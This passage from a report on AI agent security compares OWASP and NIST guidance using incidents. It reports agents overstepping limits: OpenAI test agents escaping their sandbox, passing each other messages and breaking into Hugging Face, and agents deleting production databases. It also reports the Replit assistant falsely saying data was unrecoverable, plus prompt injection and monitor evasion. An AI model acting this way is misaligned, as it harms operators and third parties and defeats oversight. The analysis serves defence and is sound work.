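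The attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 targeted an earlier stage, the publishing of a trusted project's software. LiteLLM gives programs a single way to send requests to many language models, and many agent frameworks depend on it. On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the added code searched a machine for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's own.

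PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to a publishing token that leaked through a compromised copy of Trivy. Trivy is a security scanner, so LiteLLM lost its token to a tool that it ran for protection. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three contributing factors:

- Every step of the build process ran in one shared environment.
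- The publishing credentials sat in that environment as permanent secrets.
- LiteLLM hadn't pinned Trivy to a known version.

All three have a counterpart in zero trust. Segmentation would have kept the scanner from reaching the publishing credentials, and a credential created only at release would not have been there to steal. Either change would probably have blocked this route. Dholakia and Jaff announced plans for both, and for signatures that let users verify where a release came from.

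Exposure also depended on how users installed LiteLLM. People who ran its official container image avoided the poisoned code because the image pins its dependencies. Others had not chosen to install LiteLLM but received the poisoned code through another package that required it.

Suppose the manufacturer rebuilt its invoice agent that morning and installed a poisoned version. If the bank's payment key was stored in the agent's settings, the thief would have stolen it. If the key was stored only in the payment gateway, on a separate machine, the thief would have gotten a token that expires after ten minutes instead.

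Published accounts of this attack disagree about its duration and origin. LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. Help Net Security reports three hours and nearly 47,000 downloads, and attributes the attack to a bot called "hackerbot-claw" that needed no human direction after its launch. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) instead links it to the wider TeamPCP campaign, which began with Trivy on 19 March.

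LiteLLM's timing is the better one to use, since it comes from the project itself and includes the minute of publication. The bot's role is harder to settle. It affects how people count the incident, which may have been both an attack on software that agents use and an attack by an agent.

### A deleted database with no attacker

In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. Help Net Security reports that it also invented thousands of records and falsely claimed the data was unrecoverable.

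If the same instruction had been enforced as a permission, the database would have rejected the command whatever the model produced. The deletion is therefore easy to classify as "prevented".

An access rule could have kept invented records out of the production database, but not out of the assistant's answers. The false claim about restoring the data could have done lasting harm if the user had believed it and given up on recovery. That claim resembles ASI09, except that no attacker was using the agent to mislead anyone. The remedy is a backup that the agent can't touch and a person who checks it.

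Help Net Security concludes from OWASP's discussion of the case that the excessive permissions that allowed the accident are the same ones an attacker would use through prompt injection. Removing the right to delete therefore helps protect a company against both accidents and attacks.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, weren't under an attacker's control either. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through an internal service, according to OpenAI's technical report.

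The agents found ways to leave one another messages in that service and used flaws in it to reach the internet, where they searched for solutions to their test tasks. They came across exposed credentials of Hugging Face users and exploited them together with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of its production workers, the programs that process datasets, and had downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents four days later.

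The tests encouraged this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed in their messages. The agents rarely gave up, and as they put in more effort, some moved on to methods outside the task.

The case fits at least four OWASP codes. The agents departed from their purpose (ASI10), used other people's credentials (ASI03), escaped the environment meant to contain their code (ASI05) and acted on one another's messages (ASI07). In one exchange, an agent wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't harm real systems outside its task, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Signed messages wouldn't have helped, because the sender really was another agent.

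The zero-trust controls had mixed results. OpenAI had given many agents the same credential for the package service, a practice that OWASP and NIST both warn about. In June, agents used it to obtain administrator rights. OpenAI discovered this after an outage, removed the shared credential from new work on 5 and 6 July, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through another flaw and set up a new message board that didn't require a login. Separate identities would have made the agents easier to trace, but this sequence suggests they wouldn't have prevented the escape.

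Stronger segmentation probably would have closed the main route. The agents could contact the package service, which could contact the internet. OpenAI later removed the service from this environment.

Monitoring produced a warning in time, but it did not lead to action. On 27 June, a security tool reported suspicious scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to one of these tests and advised that the run could continue. An internal team had also noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't realise what the messages meant. NIST's tenets require an organisation to collect this kind of evidence, but someone still has to judge when a harmless-looking test has become dangerous.

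At Hugging Face, the agents used stolen credentials to join the company's private network, which got them past code repository protections that depended on network location. Under zero trust, network location alone is not grounds for access, and authorizing each request separately might have slowed the agents, although they had also stolen a key to the repositories.

In another incident, narrow permissions limited an agent's access. The agent obtained temporary credentials from a production machine and could read information about that machine, but the permissions blocked its attempts to list more of the surrounding system and read the secrets stored there.

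OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also says that, in preliminary experiments, a second model that reviews risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. These claims are plausible, but OpenAI made them in hindsight, knowing what to look for. The events of 27 June also showed that an alert doesn't necessarily stop a run.

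Speed makes that difference larger. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over roughly four and a half days, or around 160 an hour. At that rate, if an alert arrives at midnight and someone reads it at eight, the agents will have taken about 1,300 more actions.

OpenAI commissioned two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people judge them, although it did publish some unflattering details.

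### Flaws in the controls themselves

OpenAI had provided the package service partly to keep agents off the internet, but agents got online through it. Help Net Security reports two flaws in coding tools that follow a similar pattern.

Cursor, a coding tool, let its agent run commands from an approved list without asking. An attacker could alter the agent's environment so that those commands did something harmful, and Cursor still approved them automatically. The list therefore made the attack easier. In OpenAI's Codex, text the agent produced could change the boundary of the sandbox meant to contain it.

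The Codex flaw is a failure to separate what NIST calls the control plane and the data plane. Cursor's flaw is subtler because the list stayed intact while the meaning of its entries changed.

Both flaws are evidence about what an attacker could have done. Like EchoLeak, they don't count as recorded thefts.

### What OWASP counted

OWASP has tried to collect this evidence more systematically in its *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*. The 2025 edition mostly described plausible threats. The 2026 edition lists known flaws, vendors' warnings and breach reports for nearly every category of agent risk, according to Help Net Security.

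OWASP tracked 53 agent projects, of which 28, or 53%, were coding agents. VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* attributes the data to the projects' pages on GitHub, as they stood in April 2026. OWASP also counted security advisories, which are public notices that a project has a flaw. The five projects with the most were:

| Project | Security advisories |
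|---|---|
| n8n | 57 |
| Claude Code | 22 |
| AutoGPT | 15 |
| Dify | 13 |
| Roo-Code | 11 |

Seven projects released updates at least once a day, and the fastest averaged one every eight hours. A company that used the fastest project and followed the advice to pin versions and review updates would have three updates to review every day. It would probably have to skip most of them, and some of the skipped updates might contain urgent fixes.

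OWASP also links prompt injection to six of its ten risks. Help Net Security goes further, claiming in a headline that prompt injection "drives most" security failures of agents in production. The OWASP count can't establish this because it only shows how many risk categories prompt injection can contribute to, and some categories may contain far more incidents than others.

Of the six cases above, only EchoLeak clearly depended on prompt injection. The messages between OpenAI's agents had a similar effect, but no attacker wrote them. Six cases selected for variety can't refute the headline either, but they do show that a company could block every injected instruction and still lose its data through a stolen token.

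### Why the counts don't measure risk

An advisory records a flaw that someone found and a project chose to publish, whether or not an attacker ever used it. A careful project that publishes every flaw will have more advisories than one that fixes its flaws quietly, so a buyer who avoided n8n because of its 57 advisories might end up with a less secure product.

The number of advisories also depends on how many people are looking for flaws. Suppose two projects each contain 100 flaws. Researchers use the popular one every day and find 40, while a handful of people examine the obscure one and find 5. The popular project then has eight times as many advisories, even though both have the same number of flaws. Coding agents probably attract extra attention because the people who find software flaws are often programmers who use such tools.

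Then there is the missing denominator. The counts don't include how many organisations run each project, how many tasks the agents perform or how much access they have. With invented numbers of installations, the ranking can easily reverse:

- Project A: 57 advisories ÷ 1,000,000 installations = 5.7 per 100,000
- Project B: 11 advisories ÷ 50,000 installations = 22 per 100,000

Even these rates wouldn't measure danger, since one serious flaw can matter more than twenty small ones.

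Incident records are also biased toward incidents that a company noticed and reported. Hugging Face published its break-in, and OpenAI's agents left logs, but the manufacturer's bank would probably record the forged invoice as ordinary payment fraud. Public code is also easier to watch than private systems. The 53 projects OWASP followed have pages on GitHub, but an agent that a company built for its own accounts department doesn't appear there. The share of coding agents among those projects therefore can't be taken as their share of all agents in use.

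Surveys could fill some of these gaps by asking a known group of companies how many agents they run and how many incidents they had. The answers would mean little without the sample, the sponsor and the exact question, since "incident" might cover anything from a wrong summary to a stolen database. Help Net Security repeats an IBM survey figure about unapproved AI tools but gives neither the sample nor the question. The figure also describes companies' policies rather than incidents, so it can't be used to calculate an incident rate.

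The manufacturer can at least keep a denominator for its own agent. If it processes 60 invoices a night for 250 nights, it handles 15,000 in a year. Suppose it finds no fraud among them. A common statistical rule gives an approximate upper limit for the true rate, with 95% confidence:

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ 15,000 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000

A year with no recorded fraud is therefore still compatible with an average of three frauds in the next. The rule also assumes that every invoice carries the same independent risk and that the company would notice every fraud. But fraudsters tend to reuse methods that work, and white text on a white page is easy to miss.

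## Where do the two frameworks conflict in practice?

OWASP and NIST both recommend most of the controls that were missing in those incidents, but some of these controls interfere with each other when a company applies them all at full strength.

Neither framework appears to forbid anything the other requires. Both favour least privilege and a central policy engine. Each also contains a warning against overdoing its own advice. NIST cites research on security fatigue, and OWASP lists misplaced trust in agents (ASI09) alongside its recommendations for human approval.

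The two frameworks conflict when a company implements both with one manager, one policy engine and one log. Some of the conflicts aren't strictly between OWASP and NIST. The disagreement about risk scores is largely between NIST's 2020 and 2026 publications, and the one about what counts as an incident comes from guidance that NIST issued with two other agencies in October 2026.

### More approvals, less attention

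Under zero trust, the system keeps re-evaluating whether a subject should have access. NIST's architecture doesn't require a person to do this, but asking a person for approval is the easiest check to add to an agent. If each extra request makes the reviewer read the next one less carefully, the added approvals increase the risk OWASP describes under ASI09 (Human-Agent Trust Exploitation).

In an SC Media column, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks calls for an extra check on every high-risk action, such as a transfer of money, even when the agent has authenticated fully and seems to behave normally. He also warns that low-value prompts cause approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" without reviewing. Every payment the invoice agent makes is a transfer of money, so if the extra check were the manager's approval, she would face 60 requests a night.

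The largest measurement of this effect is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, had 1,053 paid testers work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

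That drop is consistent with fatigue, but the rate started at only 17%, so most testers who saw the command early approved it before they'd had much time to get tired. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than the manager would about her company's money. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was replacing the prompts with its own automated check. Even so, the check blocked 89% of the same commands, a gap too large to dismiss.

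According to Anthropic, people in ordinary use approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The rejection rate suggests that people read the plans, though they may reject one because they'd prefer another. Most permission prompts concern harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness.

Poor prompts make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analyses. In 80 of them, approval was automatic, often because users had turned off prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files. A request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

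Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that reviewers have to judge whether each step is accurate and safe while pursuing their own goals. For example, a manager who wants invoices paid is also supposed to stop any payment that is inaccurate or unsafe.

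*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that it is safest to request approval for some actions but not all, though it relies on modelling and not on a study of people. An experiment by Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gives reason to doubt that fewer prompts are always safer. Yan had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action and another relied on a model's review. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money.

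The standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they blocked less of the overreach than requiring approval for every action did, by 20.1 percentage points (statistical range 8.1 to 32.1). Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and people approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. Eighteen prompts may be too few for fatigue to matter much, but the result still shows that fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to better decisions.

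The company should therefore set fixed "allow" and "never" rules for routine cases and ask the manager only about the few that need attention. In a talk covered by Biometric Update, NIST's Ryan Galluzzo warned that policies for agents must avoid "consent exhaustion". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists alternatives to approving every action, including reviewing plans before execution and flagging irreversible steps. A plan approved before the agent opens a PDF can't cover what the agent decides after reading it, so a change of bank details still needs its own approval request.

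A user's approval should cover only the request she was asked to approve. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* recommends that high-risk confirmations require something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a physical passkey, because the agent might otherwise approve its own request.

If the manager did no better than Anthropic's testers, cutting her requests from 60 to three might raise her chance of catching the forged invoice from about 5% to 17%. She would probably do better than that, because bank accounts shown side by side are easier to check than computer commands, but the gateway should still refuse the payment until the telephone check is recorded.

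An attacker can also cause the fatigue on purpose. The *Singapore Consensus* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out. A fraudster could send the manufacturer 40 slightly odd but harmless invoices before the forged one, so the company should limit how many review requests one sender can trigger.

### Full records and the agents that read them

Under NIST's seventh tenet, organisations should collect as much information as they can, and agents give them a reason to collect more. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports participants' concern that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss prompt injection. They wanted "reasoning-layer telemetry", which for the invoice agent would include what the model read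 and how it arrived at each step. An investigator often can't recreate an incident by running the agent again, because it may behave differently the second time, so the cause may be lost if nobody recorded what the agent read.

OWASP's advice on memory and credentials favours keeping sensitive material apart, whereas a complete log gathers it in one place. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices issued in October 2026 by NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, calls for preserving reasoning traces and rejected tool calls, according to lawyers writing in The National Law Review. They advise companies to reconcile such record-keeping with their privacy and data-minimisation duties before an incident happens.

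A log can also carry an attack to another agent. Suppose the manufacturer has a second agent that reads the overnight log and writes the manager a summary. The log contains the full text of the forged PDF, including the white note, so the summary agent reads the same planted instructions as the invoice agent. It might then tell the manager that the supplier's change of bank was routine. According to The National Law Review, the three agencies advise treating the outputs of monitored models as possible attacks on the monitors. This advice is a precaution and gives no measured rate, so it is hard to say how often such attacks would happen.

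The manufacturer can reconcile the two demands by keeping two sets of records. In this example, the retention periods are invented:

| | Everyday log | Evidence store |
|---|---|---|
| Forged PDF | Internal document number and digital fingerprint | The whole file |
| Tool call | Tool, amount, time and decision | Every input, including account numbers |
| Model's reasoning | A reference number | Full text |
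| Readers | The manager, IT staff and the summary agent | Named investigators |
| Kept for | Two years | Six months, or longer after an incident |

The everyday log should contain only values that the company's own software creates or that fit a strict format, such as a number or a date. Any field a stranger can fill in freely, even an attachment's name, could hold an instruction. The summary agent also shouldn't have tools that change anything.

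Deleting files from the evidence store sooner protects suppliers' information, but a fraud that begins with a poisoned memory might come to light only months later, when the files may already be gone. NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, so more guidance may follow.

### Risk scores, fixed rules and intent

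Rose and colleagues consider a policy engine most adaptable when it scores each request using the subject's past behaviour. Recent advice on agents often goes further. Computer Weekly's *A new frontier* argues that an agent's permissions should adapt continuously to its behaviour and to signs of risk. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* recommends that an agency reduce or revoke an agent's privileges when its behaviour changes materially.

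NIST's 2026 tenets for agent identity, by contrast, include deterministic access decisions, meaning that the same inputs always give the same answer. Biometric Update lists such decisions among the measures needed together to stop a confused deputy. A score-based decision can also be deterministic if its weights and threshold are fixed, which narrows the conflict.

The difficulty comes from the inputs. Suppose the invoice agent's score falls during the end-of-quarter rush and the engine refuses a payment to a supplier that has been paid every month for four years. The formula hasn't changed, but the manager couldn't have predicted the refusal and may struggle to explain it to the supplier. If a language model produces the behaviour score, the same history might even get a different score on another run.

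Some vendors propose judging the agent's intent instead. In *The role of intent in securing AI agents*, Apelblat suggests activating permissions only when the agent's declared intent and circumstances fall within approved limits. Apelblat runs Token Security, which sells identity security for agents. The idea addresses a gap, because two agents can make the same call for different purposes. But a declaration that the model writes is as unreliable as its stated reason for a tool call. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent should convey its intent but don't answer the question.

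Ordinary software can record the user's intent before the model reads anything, as the accounts portal does when the clerk selects an invoice. A fixed rule can then compare the payment with the invoice she selected.

There don't seem to be published tests that compare scores, fixed rules and declared intent on the same agent. A cautious design lets only fixed rules grant access and uses everything else to add restrictions:

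payment goes ahead = all fixed rules pass AND (nothing unusual OR the manager confirms)

In the quarter-end case, the payment passes the fixed rules but goes to the manager because the workload is unusual, and the manager can release it. The forged invoice fails the rule on new bank accounts, and neither a good score nor a plausible statement of intent can override that. A model that the attacker has fooled can at worst fail to raise a concern, because it can't approve anything the rules forbid.

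This design delays legitimate payments more often, and too many delayed payments would exhaust the manager again, so the company could use it only where money is at stake. Biometric Update reports that organisations apply the tenets according to the risk of an agent's transactions, so a simple score may be enough for looking up a purchase order. The gateway should also record each score it uses so that an investigator can repeat the decision later.

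### Refusals and outages that spread

Under NIST's architecture, the policy decision point must approve all access to a resource. Infosecurity Magazine's opinion article *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals* similarly argues that a gateway must check each agent's call against an explicit policy before the call reaches its target. But a decision point that every agent depends on can start a cascading failure (OWASP's ASI08).

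For example, if the policy engine fails at 2 a.m., the invoice agent can't pay the steel supplier. With each component acting as the company configured it, the invoice agent reports "payment failed" to a purchasing agent, which interprets this as a dispute and moves the next order to a more expensive supplier.

The delay that checks add in normal operation is easier to estimate. Assume that a task needs 40 sequential tool calls, and that a fixed rule at the gateway takes 0.05 seconds to check a call, including the network, a second model takes 1.5 seconds, and a person takes ten minutes to respond.

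| Check | Calls checked | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 40 | 2 seconds |
| Second model | 40 | 1 minute |
| Person, for irreversible calls only | 2 | 20 minutes |
| Person, for every call | 40 | 6 hours 40 minutes |

People account for nearly all the delay, so the manufacturer gains little by making its rules faster. Mistaken refusals matter more. If the gateway wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate calls, and each refusal is independent of the others, the chance that a task meets at least one is:

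1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

If the policy engine decides correctly on 99% of legitimate calls, about a third of 40-call tasks would still run into a wrong refusal. If the engine is also unavailable for one call in a thousand, about 4% of those tasks would run into an outage, as would about 11% of tasks that chain three agents making 40 calls each. These outage figures assume independent failures, but real outages tend to stop every agent at once, which is when the effects spread.

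Retries can make an outage worse. Suppose three agents in a chain each try a failing request three times, and the last agent calls the policy engine. One payment can then produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests to an engine that is already failing.

An agent that is refused permission may also look for another way to finish its task. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several permission requests, but the agent carried on with a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. At Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead, but the automated check blocked it. The SC Media column mentions a worse outcome at PocketOS in April 2026, where a Cursor coding agent hit a credential mismatch and then deleted the company's production database and its backups.

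The manufacturer should still block unchecked payments, but the gateway can address these problems by returning different answers for "refused" and "unable to decide". After a refusal, the agent's software ends that step. If the gateway can't decide, the software pauses the task and tells the other agents that the payment is pending, so the purchasing agent has no reason to change suppliers. Only one agent in the chain should retry, waiting longer after each attempt. Each request needs a reference number, so that a retry after a time-out doesn't pay the supplier twice. Biometric Update's article describes a similar arrangement for access requests, in which an identical retry returns the original tracking number.

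While the engine is down, the gateway could reuse recent approvals for reading purchase orders, but not for payments.

Backup policy engines wouldn't keep a purchasing agent working if a site it relied on refused its purchases. Amazon, for example, blocked Meta's shopping agent from buying on its site, partly because the agent didn't identify itself, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

Stopping a hijacked agent involves a similar trade-off. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the October guidance includes policies for shutting agents down when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. This is sensible for a dangerous test, but at the manufacturer, a broken monitor could halt every agent. Taking away only the right to pay would do less damage, and participants in NIST's workshop discussed a version of this called authorization-scoped containment.

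### Narrow access or narrow autonomy

Least privilege and least agency both make an agent safer, but they cost staff time, and a company short of time may do one and neglect the other. The manufacturer could set up its agent in four ways:

| | Agent acts alone | Manager approves each payment |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow access | It pays only accounts on record for 90 days, at any hour | It prepares payments to those accounts, and she releases them |
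| Broad access | It uses her payment key overnight | It uses her payment key, but she approves each payment first |

A company in a hurry is likely to choose between narrow access with full autonomy and broad access with approvals. Narrow access blocks the forged invoice because the bank account is too new, while approvals block it only if the manager notices the new account. The forged email asking for early payment for steel passes the access rule because it uses the real supplier's account, but a manager who knows that the steel hasn't arrived could stop the payment. Access rules stop the mistakes that someone anticipated, and an attentive manager can catch some of the others.

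*Let the Agent Do It?* finds that agents can stay within their permissions and still exceed the task, which is an argument for limiting autonomy as well as access. An agent that appears to have little autonomy can also exceed its task if its access is broad. Biometric Update's article describes a test assistant whose job was to file requests for access. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access directly. No attacker was involved. If the assistant had been able only to file requests, the attempt would have been harmless.

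People widen an agent's access to reduce interruptions. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule letting it run some commands without asking. Many of those rules covered any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic post, explains that a sandbox is safe but someone has to configure it for each new capability, which is one reason people don't choose narrow access instead.

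The manufacturer should probably narrow the agent's access first, because access rules work even when human reviewers are asleep or tired. It can then require approval for any irreversible action the agent could still take, such as sending a payment, but not for drafting a query to a supplier. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly suggests that permission prompts show whether an action is recoverable, with stronger warnings for those that aren't.

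Sometimes the agent will need an access right that nobody predicted. The company can grant it for one supplier and one task and let it expire. If the company makes every exception permanent, the agent will have the manager's full access again within a year or so.

### When is a hijacked agent a "control incident"?

The texts come closest to conflicting over how to classify actions that result from a prompt injection. The October practices define an "SI control incident" ("SI" for super intelligence) as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set. In a footnote, NIST, NSA and CISA explain that they count actions resulting from a prompt injection as instructed, and therefore don't treat them as the primary cause of a control incident.

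OWASP puts the same actions first on its list, as ASI01. An unauthorised payment can therefore fall into different categories depending on why the agent made it, even though the agencies give "unauthorized financial transactions" as a possible control incident. These classifications are judgements:

| Event | OWASP code | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text makes the invoice agent pay a fraudster | ASI01 | No |
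| The agent ignores mismatches to shorten its queue | ASI10 | Yes, if it is significant and breaks company policy |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during tests | ASI03, ASI05, ASI07, ASI10 | Yes |
| Hidden text starts a fraud, and after a refusal the agent uses a colleague's stored login on its own initiative | ASI01, ASI03 | Arguably, for the second part |

The exclusion reasonably separates control incidents, which an AI system causes, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a system or its information, although the two can overlap. They also need different remedies. A company whose agent followed a stranger's instructions needs to limit what text from strangers can influence. If the agent exceeded its task without such instructions, the problem may lie in the model or its goal. The forged invoice would normally still be covered as a cybersecurity incident. The agencies also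 wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, although they say companies that deploy such agents may use them.

The two frameworks conflict when someone counts or reports incidents. A count of control incidents would leave out attacks that a count based on OWASP's codes would include, so the two totals can't be compared directly. Soon after a bad payment, the manufacturer may not know which definition applies because nobody has found the white text yet.

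The practices have also drawn criticism over monitoring. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Ariel Parnes (2026), chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, objects that Practice 3.2 leaves identity, OAuth grants and tokens out of the layers to monitor. The objection is right about the list itself, which the National Law Review gives as the model, the harness (the software around the model), the host machine and the network.

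NIST, NSA and CISA address identity in preparation and response, but do not name it as a layer in detection. They list credential management and zero-trust controls among the basic preparations, and their first practice is to limit agents' access in line with least privilege. Their response practices include revoking any credentials an agent has accessed. The document also refers to a separate report on protecting identity tokens, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

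That omission matters most to a victim. If another company's agent used a stolen token to break into the manufacturer's accounting system, the manufacturer couldn't inspect that agent's model, harness or host. Its own login and token records might be its best evidence. For its own invoice agent, the manufacturer needs to monitor the agent itself as well as its identity records, because a hijacked agent signs in normally.

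NIST may eventually address both kinds of incident together. MeriTalk reports that the agency is considering a Part A of its main incident-response guide for cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible Part B for misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. Until then, the manufacturer can record each incident separately from its cause. The first entry for the forged invoice would list the payment, amount and account, with the cause marked "unknown". After examining the PDF, the company can add ASI01 and decide whom to tell.
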